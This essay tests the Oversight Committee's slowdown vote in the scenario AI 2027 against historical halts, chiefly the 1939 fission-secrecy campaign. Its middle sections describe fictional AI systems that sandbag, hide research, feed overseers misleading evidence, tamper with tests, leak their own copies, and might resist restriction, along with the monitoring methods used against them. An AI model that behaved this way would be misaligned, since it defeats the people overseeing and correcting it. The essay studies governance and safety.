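# Can a few people halt a strategic technology? Historical tests of the slowdown decisions in AI scenarios

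## What is being tested, and by which past decisions

An AI scenario is a written story about how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years, with dates, organisations (often invented), and decisions and their consequences. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research and builds systems more capable than any human. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act as governments and companies, and its stated aim is accurate prediction. The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, instead show how different assumptions about progress and power lead to different choices for policymakers, without predicting a single outcome.

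A branch point is the moment when a scenario splits into different stories depending on one decision. In *AI 2027* it comes in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Kokotajlo and colleagues trace the fault to training. Outside a narrow range of checkable tasks, training rewards answers that look honest as much as answers that are, so Agent-4 ends up with whatever goals earned the best scores. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and a Chinese project, DeepCent, is two months behind. The story ends with an AI killing everyone if OpenBrain carries on, but if it goes back to a weaker model and rebuilds from there, control stays with humans, though only a few of them.

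A fictional Oversight Committee of company and government representatives makes the choice, splitting its ten votes six to four. So few people decide partly because the work is secret. OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house, and early in 2027 the only people who know what they can do are the immediate team, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen officials, and Chinese spies. Progress is also too fast for a legislature on its ordinary timetable to keep up. By September 2027 the company makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. When a whistleblower tells the press, Congress sends subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause, but the committee still makes the decision. In their summary of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the people deciding would lose a great deal of power by slowing down.

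The claim under test is that a group small enough to meet in one room, believing that a rival is close behind, will sometimes stop or slow a strategic technology at a critical moment, and that its decision will hold long enough to matter. A strategic technology is one that those in power expect to change the balance between states or firms. A rival is any state, laboratory or firm that the group believes is pursuing the same technology. A few-person slowdown choice is the group's decision to stop or slow the technology.

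Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain races on, because it seemed to them the most plausible, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. Past cases therefore need only show that small groups can stop under conditions at all like those in the story, not that they usually do. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes those conditions harsher by giving OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind.

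A negotiated slowdown is a separate matter. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that calls for a deal among all major world powers, including a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a year. Each side loses less by stopping if it can check that the other has stopped too. The Oversight Committee has to decide without that assurance, and its members think a last-minute treaty is unlikely.

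### The five cases

Each of these cases involves a small group and a technology that others could also pursue. They differ in almost everything else.

- Fission secrecy, 1939–1940. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, and a handful of colleagues asked laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to keep results on uranium chain reactions out of print. A team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot would not hold back, and only more than a year later, according to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, did physicists' censorship of themselves become fairly complete.
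- The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (GAC), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950.
- Biological weapons, 1969–1970. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and three months later he extended the decision to toxins. The country closed its offensive programme and destroyed its stocks.
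- Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976. In July 1974 a group around the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments that joined genes from different species. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended that the work go on under strict guidelines.
- AI laboratories, 2023–2026. Leaders of AI companies began to publish conditions under which they would halt their own work, and by late 2026 some had interrupted training or held back a model. These stops are too recent for anyone to know what they will have achieved.

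### Kinds of halt

"Halt" here refers to all of these stops. It covers three acts that require very different things of the people who perform them.

A pause is a stop made with the intention or possibility of resuming. In March 1939 Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, asked the *Physical Review* to delay papers that he, Szilard and others had already submitted. Szilard's circle then proposed a wider scheme in which a journal would receive each paper as usual, certifying who had made the discovery first, but print it later. Authors gave up very little under this arrangement, which also made the delay easy to abandon, and Fermi saw no point in it once a French paper on the same subject had appeared. OpenBrain's safety team also asks for a pause when it proposes putting Agent-4 aside until further tests show what is wrong with it.

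A moratorium is a pause that the practitioners of a field agree to observe. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that one purpose of the 1974 moratorium was to gain time for a conference on the risks. No superior had ordered it, so it depended on the consent of everyone able to do the experiments. A company that shelves its own model, by contrast, can instruct its staff but has no control over its competitors.

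Renunciation means giving up a technology or weapon with no plan to return to it. GAC members disagreed about how firm such a commitment should be. Six wanted it unqualified and wrote in the General Advisory Committee (1949) report that "a super bomb should never be produced". Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge. According to the report, some members would have made American restraint conditional on the Soviet reply.

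Renunciation is not necessarily the hardest of the three, though it sounds the most drastic. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought had little military use for a country with a nuclear arsenal. The Oversight Committee is asked only for a pause, but its members believe that whoever leads in the technology will control the future. Permanently giving up a weapon thought useless may take less resolve than setting aside a decisive one for three months, so Nixon's decision is not straightforward evidence for the slowdown ending.

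The missing quantity is competitive pressure, the expected loss from stopping while a rival continues. This is the chance that the rival gets ahead because of the halt, multiplied by the harm if it does, so the pressure is small if either factor is small enough. For example, there is almost no pressure from a rival one week behind in a useless weapon or twenty years behind in a decisive one.

Strong pressure can also have nothing to do with war. Weart reports that Joliot's team feared that if others published first, the team would be eclipsed and would struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power. The biologists of 1974 also had careers and discoveries at stake. But no government then expected to lose a war over gene splicing, and the technology fits the definition of "strategic" only loosely. The 1974 case is therefore better evidence on whether a profession can stop its own work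 than on whether it can do so under threat.

### Five questions

The same five questions will be put to every case.

1. Who could decide? A story in which a few people settle the outcome requires that those people have the authority to settle it. The GAC was an advisory body, a group whose recommendation binds nobody until someone with authority adopts it. Even the Atomic Energy Commission, which it advised, could not settle the matter: in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners conceded that they could not finally resolve the question of the Super among themselves. Szilard in 1939 was further still from power. He had no job, and no standing from which to give any laboratory an order.

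2. What did they know? People decide on what they believe at the time, and hindsight makes some of them look foolish and others wise. In March 1939 the Columbia group put the yield at about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible, and both Fermi and Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb would come of it. At Asilomar, by Berg's account, there were few data on which to base a judgment. The danger in the first case was real. In the second, hundreds of millions of experiments over the next thirty years produced no documented hazard to public health. Neither group could have known which situation it was in, and the Oversight Committee, with its circumstantial evidence, could not either.

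3. How near was the rival? Two distances matter here. The one the group believed in explains its decision, and the real one determines what the decision cost. The GAC majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have a Super within a decade. They advised restraint, in other words, while believing that there was probably time. The Oversight Committee believes that it has two months.

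4. What did stopping cost? The answer separates restraint from indifference. The General Advisory Committee majority argued that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs would serve about as well for reprisal as a Super of their own. If they were right, going without was cheap in military terms. Their advice is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the proposition that people will forgo a decisive weapon, since the people who gave it did not think the weapon decisive. Private costs belong under this heading too, such as the physicists' claim to a discovery or the power that officials in the scenario would have to surrender.

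5. How long did the halt hold? A halt has to last as long as the task it makes room for. The biologists needed time to hold a conference and got about seven months, from the publication of Berg's letter to the meeting at Asilomar. OpenBrain needs time to find out what is wrong with Agent-4 and to build a more transparent replacement. A pause that collapses after a fortnight would give it neither, while a full stop of more than two months would use up its lead unless DeepCent slowed down as well.

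### Deciding to stop, and making the stop last

The slowdown ending requires that a small group under pressure chooses to stop, and that its choice then takes effect and lasts. A case can support one of these while counting against the other.

The physicists of 1939 show that an effort to stop can fail even after one group agrees to it. When Szilard first raised the idea of secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought secrecy a breach of scientific morality, but in March, after a long discussion with Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, he agreed to go along with the majority and hold the papers back. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short biography, attributes the effort's collapse largely to Joliot's refusal. In his April 1939 correspondence with Szilard, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but wrote that to be effective it would have to cover every laboratory capable of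 taking up the question.

In 1949, no member of the General Advisory Committee present would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super. According to Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the government overruled this unanimous opposition. The stop failed because the government rejected advice it had asked for, rather than because an outside laboratory went ahead.

The recombinant DNA moratorium met both conditions. Scientists called for it, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes compliance as universal, although many scientists protested. The moratorium relied on goodwill, but the 1976 guidelines could be enforced because the National Institutes of Health paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold the money.

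Five cases are too few to estimate how often small groups halt a technology, but they can show at what points a halt can fail. The failure of 1949 is less of a concern for the slowdown ending, because the Oversight Committee has authority over OpenBrain and can have Agent-4 switched off. The failure of 1939 applies almost unchanged, because DeepCent could pursue the same research and nobody on the committee has authority over it.

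## How the slowdown vote in AI 2027 works

The Oversight Committee has had authority over OpenBrain for at most a few weeks when it votes. In September 2027, the company's leaders alone consider the safety team's request to go back to the previous model, Agent-3. They are interested but continue with Agent-4 because the evidence is thin and a rival is close. Both reasons still hold in October, but by then the public knows about Agent-4 and government officials have a say in what happens to it.

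### What the committee has in front of it

The technical evidence in *AI 2027* starts with two odd test results. First, when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, meaning research on keeping AI systems to the goals their developers intended. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been holding back. Second, researchers use probes, which are tools for detecting patterns in a network's internal activity, and these repeatedly indicate that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while it is working on something unrelated.

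Either result could have an innocent explanation. AI systems often respond to small changes in ways nobody can explain, and the probes are prone to false alarms. The alignment team also made some models misaligned on purpose. The company's training failed to remove the fault, and its tests could not reliably detect it. Agent-4 could therefore be misaligned without anyone being able to tell, but the experiment does not show whether it is. Sceptics inside OpenBrain add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 watching it.

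AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would have caught the scheming. The memo, the leak and the vote all depend on its discovery, so some luck is needed before anyone has the chance to show resolve by voting for a slowdown.

A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The newspaper's story covers misalignment, but it also reports that Agent-4 has alarming abilities in biological weapons and persuasion and could do most white-collar jobs. Many legislators want to stop AI, some mainly because of unemployment, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The committee comes under great pressure to act, but much of that pressure has little to do with whether Agent-4 is pursuing its own goals.

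White House officials have mixed motives too. They are frightened by how often AI progress has surprised them over the past year, and they worry about job losses and about a private company growing too powerful. Fear of misalignment is a reason to switch Agent-4 off, but fear of OpenBrain's power is a reason to take control of it and keep it running.

The government creates the committee without a new law, by expanding a contract it has had with OpenBrain since 2026. Several government employees sit on this joint management committee alongside the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. It tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established the oversight the company needed. After that announcement, the administration can defend a decision to continue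 more easily than the company could have alone.

### The case on each side, and the CEO's compromise

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They say that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project now depends on a system that may be working against it. They argue that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if the company keeps trusting Agent-4. Agent-4 already runs much of OpenBrain's day-to-day work, including its defences against hackers, so shutting it down would be more disruptive than it would have been a few months earlier.

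Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead. They see only two ways to slow down without losing it, and neither looks likely. The government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably through physical attacks, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Their argument assumes that DeepCent will keep going whatever OpenBrain does. The historical cases also depend mostly on this kind of assumption about rivals.

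The CEO, who only pretends to be neutral, then suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 would receive more safety training and better monitoring while the company proceeded at almost full speed. This would appeal to a member worried about both Agent-4 and China, because it seems to address the first worry without worsening the second. But the alignment team's experiments had shown that further training might leave a misaligned system's goals intact. If the worried researchers are right, the compromise would amount to continuing as before.

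### Two votes apart

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would turn one result into the other.

*AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. Both are equally present in the story just before the committee votes to race. The slowdown ending adds no new test result, and DeepCent is no further behind. The story does not identify the two members who vote differently, or say whether they come from the company or the government. It therefore shows what might follow if a divided group stopped, but does not explain what would make one stop. That explanation has to come from the past cases.

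After the vote to race, OpenBrain adopts something close to the CEO's compromise. It revises its written rules for Agent-4 and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. By November the members are delighted with Agent-5 and give it more autonomy.

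A second chance to slow down comes in November. China, now three months behind and alarmed by its own researchers' warnings, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. In October the argument against slowing down was that China was too close, and a group persuaded by both arguments will not stop however near or far behind its rival is.

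### What slowing down consists of

After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running because members who want to press ahead still have influence. It begins by locking the memory that Agent-4's half a million copies share, so they have to communicate in English messages that people and weaker models can read.

OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. It previously had about ten people with real experience of the problem, and the newcomers increase its expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies contradict one another because they cannot coordinate their answers. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had made major discoveries about how AI systems work internally and had hidden them so that it could shape its successor. The company shuts Agent-4 down only after this finding. AI 2027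 adds in a footnote that most people would have been convinced by far less evidence.

This sequence splits a hard decision into two easier ones. In October the committee only has to agree that it is worth investigating whether Agent-4 is dangerous. By the time it has to give up its best system, it has much better evidence. An all-or-nothing vote on the original evidence would have been harder for the same ten people, and might well have gone the other way.

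The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in text that people can read. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train it, because unaided humans could not keep up with the pace of research and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its plans are visible. It is also much weaker, making AI research go 20 times as fast as humans alone, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain.

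OpenBrain regains the lead by taking over its American competitors' computers. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the next five US companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70% in all, but the rest is too scattered, insecure or badly needed elsewhere to be included. The scheme works because the five companies' leaders accept token payments and bring no lawsuits in return for joining the merged project and sharing in running it.

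So the slowdown ending also depends on a few people making the right second decision a month after the first. US cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent takes against them, also slow Chinese progress by about a quarter in December and by 40% in February. If the rival companies had gone to court, or the attacks had failed, the October vote could have led to the loss its opponents predicted.

OpenBrain keeps developing AI throughout the slowdown. It spends October training a weaker model, and by January 2028 it has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was at the time of the vote. In April, six months after the vote, it has a system vastly more intelligent than any human in every field. The pause applies to one model and lasts about three months, measured by how long OpenBrain takes to regain the same level of ability. The five other American companies come closest to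 a full halt, and the purpose of halting them is to help OpenBrain go faster.

DeepCent does not slow down in return. It suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it cannot see how to stop without falling behind, so it adopts a quick fix that everyone in the room thinks will probably work. In December diplomats discuss a mutual slowdown, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in or is convinced that technical checks could guarantee the other's honesty. In February the President chooses to race for superiority over China rather than seek a deal, and the small group that slowed down once does not do so again.

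### What the authors claim for it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. *AI 2027* explains in Appendix M that the slowdown ending was written differently. For that ending, they chose the outcome, humans staying in control, and then looked for the most likely way to reach it from the same branch point. This affects how far the slowdown ending can be relied on. A critic who calls it the less realistic of the two therefore disagrees with them less than it might seem.

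The same appendix says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. AI 2027 considers slowing down the better choice in October but does not endorse many of the other choices in either branch. Appendix L warns that everything after the vote is hard to predict, because predicting the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It says the concrete details are there because a story needs them, and it claims no particular attachment to this version.

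Readers have also asked why Agent-4 would let the committee restrict it. Agent-4 manages OpenBrain's cybersecurity and knows the techniques that might expose it, so it could probably tell that researchers were close to catching it. One AI 2027 author, replying to a reader online, called this the best objection the team had received so far and suggested several reasons the story could still be plausible. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics. The committee might decide without its knowledge and lock the shared memory before it could react. Trying to escape or to attack the company's systems would also have been very risky for Agent-4.

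The reader still objected that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4 if the committee might vote to slow down, and that locking the memory would take planning and testing that would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security. The author agreed that Agent-4 could plausibly have resisted, but doubted that it had a safe way to do so. He also pointed out that the race ending already depicts an Agent-4 able to talk its way out of trouble. On that view, the objection makes the slowdown ending less likely but doesn't undermine the scenario as a whole.

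He added that none of this resistance had happened in the group's tabletop exercises, but conceded that the players might have lacked imagination. This is weak evidence that resistance is unlikely, since people who find it hard to think like a superhuman system will also find it hard to play one. The exercises also don't show how often a real group would slow down. The introduction to *AI 2027* mentions them but doesn't report how many players voted each way. That count would still be useful, because it would at least show whether people given these inputs tend to stop when nothing real is at stake.

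### Several rivals, and an AI that resists

In the same group's 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has close American competitors, and Agent-4 acts before the decision on whether to slow down.

The decision moves from a committee to the President. After the memo leaks, he orders OpenBrain and one of its competitors, Elaris Labs, to have their best models test each other for misalignment under Department of Energy supervision. Agent-4 tampers with the evidence and casts suspicion on the other model, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House still decides that it cannot allow a system to run if the system is more likely than not to be misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. A joint oversight committee appears only after the government has moved most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

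Before the leak, the extra competitors make stopping harder, since each company fears that the others will overtake it if it pauses. Once the government steps in, the effect partly reverses. Elaris has a model nearly as good as Agent-4 and apparently more trustworthy, so the country would still have an advanced AI if Agent-4 were shut down. The President gives up only one company's product, whereas the committee in the original story gives up the best system the United States has. The new scenario also assumes a somewhat more competent government and a slightly easier alignment problem, so the extra competitors do not explain the whole difference.

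A few people make the right decision to shut down Agent-4, but too late to stop every copy. Agent-4 has already arranged for Chinese hackers to get a copy, and copies later spread to other countries. The United States falls behind China for a time. The story ends with an arms-control treaty that keeps the peace on Earth, but humanity loses three-quarters of space's resources to the misaligned systems.

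### Replacing the vote with a deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, calls for a verified slowdown between the United States and China. In its story, an agreement between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike the earlier scenario, *AI 2040* is a recommendation. It describes what the AI Futures Project says should happen and finds plausible enough to aim for.

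Kokotajlo set out the plan in an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview recorded in late July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first aim is to buy time by preventing AI systems from rapidly improving their own successors. Companies would also publish how they train their models, which would help outsiders check for dangerous practices. As knowledge spread, other firms and countries would catch up, so that no small group controlled the technology. Finally, both sides would be able to undo the progress made under the agreement. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so a race that resumed after several years would be much faster than the one the deal interrupted. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down.

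Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, so the parties would not have to trust each other's word. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his argument, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later devices perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, engineers believe such checks would work, but their governments do not. Plan A depends on persuading the governments, which would probably have to start building the equipment well before any crisis.

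Kokotajlo's comments in the interview also cast doubt on the timetable of the earlier slowdown. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an aligned model three months after the vote and superintelligence three months after that. Asked in 2026 why companies could not fix such problems as they went along, he said that solving alignment would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. With only human researchers, he thought, even a decade would probably not be enough. If he is right, the two-month lead that the Oversight Committee agonises over would be too short to solve alignment, even if the committee voted to slow down.

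Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely follows from American progress and would slow along with it. In the original story, DeepCent catches up within about two months of OpenBrain's slowdown. The committee members who feared losing the lead were right about DeepCent in the story, but if his later view is right, they may have been wrong about how a real Chinese project would behave.

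Plan A still requires a President to choose it, and Kokotajlo and Rodriguez discuss that decision as coming in 2028 or 2029. This timing fits Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. A President can begin negotiations without the votes of ten committee members, but the agreement has to survive for years under successors in two countries. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy depends on. He reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

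Plan A's authors think it is unlikely to happen. Friedman gives their individual estimates as 3% to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", a looser description that may explain the higher figures. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if the plan is adopted.

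In the interview he compared Plan A with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which the leading power also restrains itself to get a deal, but he thought the comparison failed in one important respect. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, whereas he thinks AI systems more likely than not would under current conditions. A leader who believed that would have a selfish reason to stop even if the rival carried on. The Oversight Committee's own researchers have told it as much, but in one of the two endings six of its ten members vote to continue.

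## Restraint by agreement among scientists: fission secrecy, 1939–1940

Szilard most wanted physicists to keep secret the number of neutrons released when a uranium nucleus splits. Neutrons are the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus. When one strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. Physicists call this fission, and news of its discovery in Germany reached New York in January 1939. A single fission releases far too little energy to matter, but if it also releases neutrons, those can split more nuclei, and the reaction might keep itself going.

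Whether a chain reaction can sustain itself depends on how many neutrons each fission releases and how many are lost. Some escape from the uranium, and nuclei that don't split absorb others. If, on average, more than one neutron per fission causes another fission, the reaction grows. With two, one fission leads to two more, then four, then eight, and after eighty steps to about a trillion trillion. With fewer than one, the reaction dies out. Columbia's estimate of two neutrons released per fission left little margin for losses, whereas three or four would have left plenty. The accepted figure today is about 2.5.

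A high count did not guarantee a bomb. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs, and in the spring of 1939 nobody had seriously considered separating out enough of it. Plutonium, the other usable material, had not yet been discovered. Physicists who thought about a bomb at all imagined one made from tons of ordinary uranium, and Weart points out that those who doubted such a bomb would work were right.

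### A campaign by letter and cable

Szilard sought secrecy before fission was discovered. In 1934 he took out a secret British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right that it wouldn't work, because he did not know about fission and had other mechanisms in mind. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" in a 2014 conversation that the researcher Katja Grace published as *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

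The discovery of fission made the old idea of a chain reaction barely respectable. Fermi's first response to it was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

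On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris that fission might release neutrons, that this could lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that the results might have to be kept out of print. He said he would send a cable if anyone in New York agreed on a definite step. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission and asked for help for another refugee, but he did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, therefore had one letter from an unemployed Hungarian about a possible future request and another from a famous physicist who appeared to be racing them. When no cable had come after some weeks, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their results.

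Their first note, published in *Nature* on 18 March, reported that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn used it to detect the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group confirmed the result with a different experiment. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then agreed to hold them back.

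Fermi favoured publishing again almost as soon as he heard of the French note. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, and that if the Americans kept their results secret, Joliot would have to do the same, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took several weeks to decide.

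Szilard used the time to recruit supporters. He and several fellow refugees, including Teller and Eugene Wigner, tried to persuade Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States. Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he agreed to help and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait, though he apparently did not post it immediately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and Szilard and his allies expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In the United States they recruited a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

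Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and friend of Halban's, finally cabled Paris on 31 March with the scheme for delayed printing. Around 5 April the French answered that the idea was very reasonable but had come too late. The American news agency Science Service had already told the press about neutrons that the Carnegie group had detected.

This was a misunderstanding, because the Carnegie neutrons came out seconds after fission, as a by-product of radioactivity in the fragments, and could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back to explain this and said that the Carnegie group had promised to hold back future papers. Joliot replied, "question studied my opinion is to publish now". On 7 April his team sent *Nature* its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and the journal printed it on 22 April.

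By then Pegram had decided in favour of publication, partly because of another misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia work, and concluded that the results were already circulating. In fact Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, after getting a promise of secrecy. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April, after Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had held them back for less than a month.

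### Why Joliot's refusal was enough

Weart describes the campaign as coming "within an inch of success". Nearly everyone whose consent was needed had agreed, but few had agreed firmly. Fermi wanted to publish but had been outvoted. Bohr disliked secrecy on principle because he saw physics as an international community that depended on openness. Wigner told the British that American scientists were willing to delay publication but knew they would lose out if others did not. Each laboratory's consent therefore depended on what it expected the others to do, and one clear refusal released them all.

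The French had concerns beyond credit and funding. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, and a certificate of priority would be worth little to them if they waited while somebody else published.

They also judged the proposal by its source, which as far as they knew was two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Fermi did write to them, but about something else. A better-organised campaign might therefore have got a different answer, so the failure is weaker evidence that scientists cannot agree on secrecy.

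A more serious objection would have applied to any version of the plan. Joliot's team thought that private copies of papers circulating among four countries would sooner or later reach Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already. German scientists could also count neutrons themselves. The experiment was difficult, and in early 1939 apparently only the Paris and New York groups were attempting it, so silence would probably have kept the number secret for a while, but it could not have done so permanently.

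Doubts about the bomb made the request easier to turn down. Yet within weeks of deciding that secrecy was not worth the trouble, the French scientists considered a bomb plausible enough to claim as their invention. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that Joliot, Halban and Kowarski filed a patent on an atomic explosive in May 1939. The patent had errors, but it correctly described keeping the material in separate pieces and bringing them together at the moment of detonation.

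*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The cables that Weart found in Szilard's papers suggest that the press release prompted it instead. In both versions, Joliot had seen, or thought he had seen, Americans publishing while they asked him to stop.

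### What publication set off

The second French paper, with its estimate of three to four neutrons, persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office about an explosive far more powerful than any in existence. They said the first country to have it would gain an advantage that others could not overcome. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

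The estimate was about one neutron too high. The Columbia figure of about two was more accurate but much less alarming, so the higher estimate probably did more to get governments interested.

At least some of the damage that people attribute to Joliot's refusal in April had probably happened by the time he refused. Every physicist who read *Nature* could already have learned from the March note that fission releases neutrons, and the French had published that note before Szilard's circle sent them a definite proposal. German officials did move fast in April. By Popp and colleagues' account, the physicist Abraham Esau gathered the first "Uranium Club" that month to look into the new source of energy. If the paper of 22 April prompted the letters, and the letters prompted the meeting, all of it happened in little more than a week.

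Accounts can also exaggerate what the governments started. Weart credits Joliot's paper with setting off officially supported research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. *New report*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of Grace's long study of Szilard, goes further and states that the paper caused several world powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. The difference matters most for Germany, where Popp and colleagues argue that a bomb programme never began.

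### How the silence took hold in 1940

The outbreak of war in September 1939 brought much of the secrecy that Szilard had failed to secure. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, each group for the sake of its own country. Papers continued to appear almost as before in the neutral countries, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union.

Szilard hoped that the American government would step in. He suggested to Lyman Briggs, chair of the new federal committee on uranium, that young physicists who gave up publication should receive extra pay, since this was a real sacrifice for people who had not yet made their names. Nothing came of it. When the committee met on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists get together and censor themselves.

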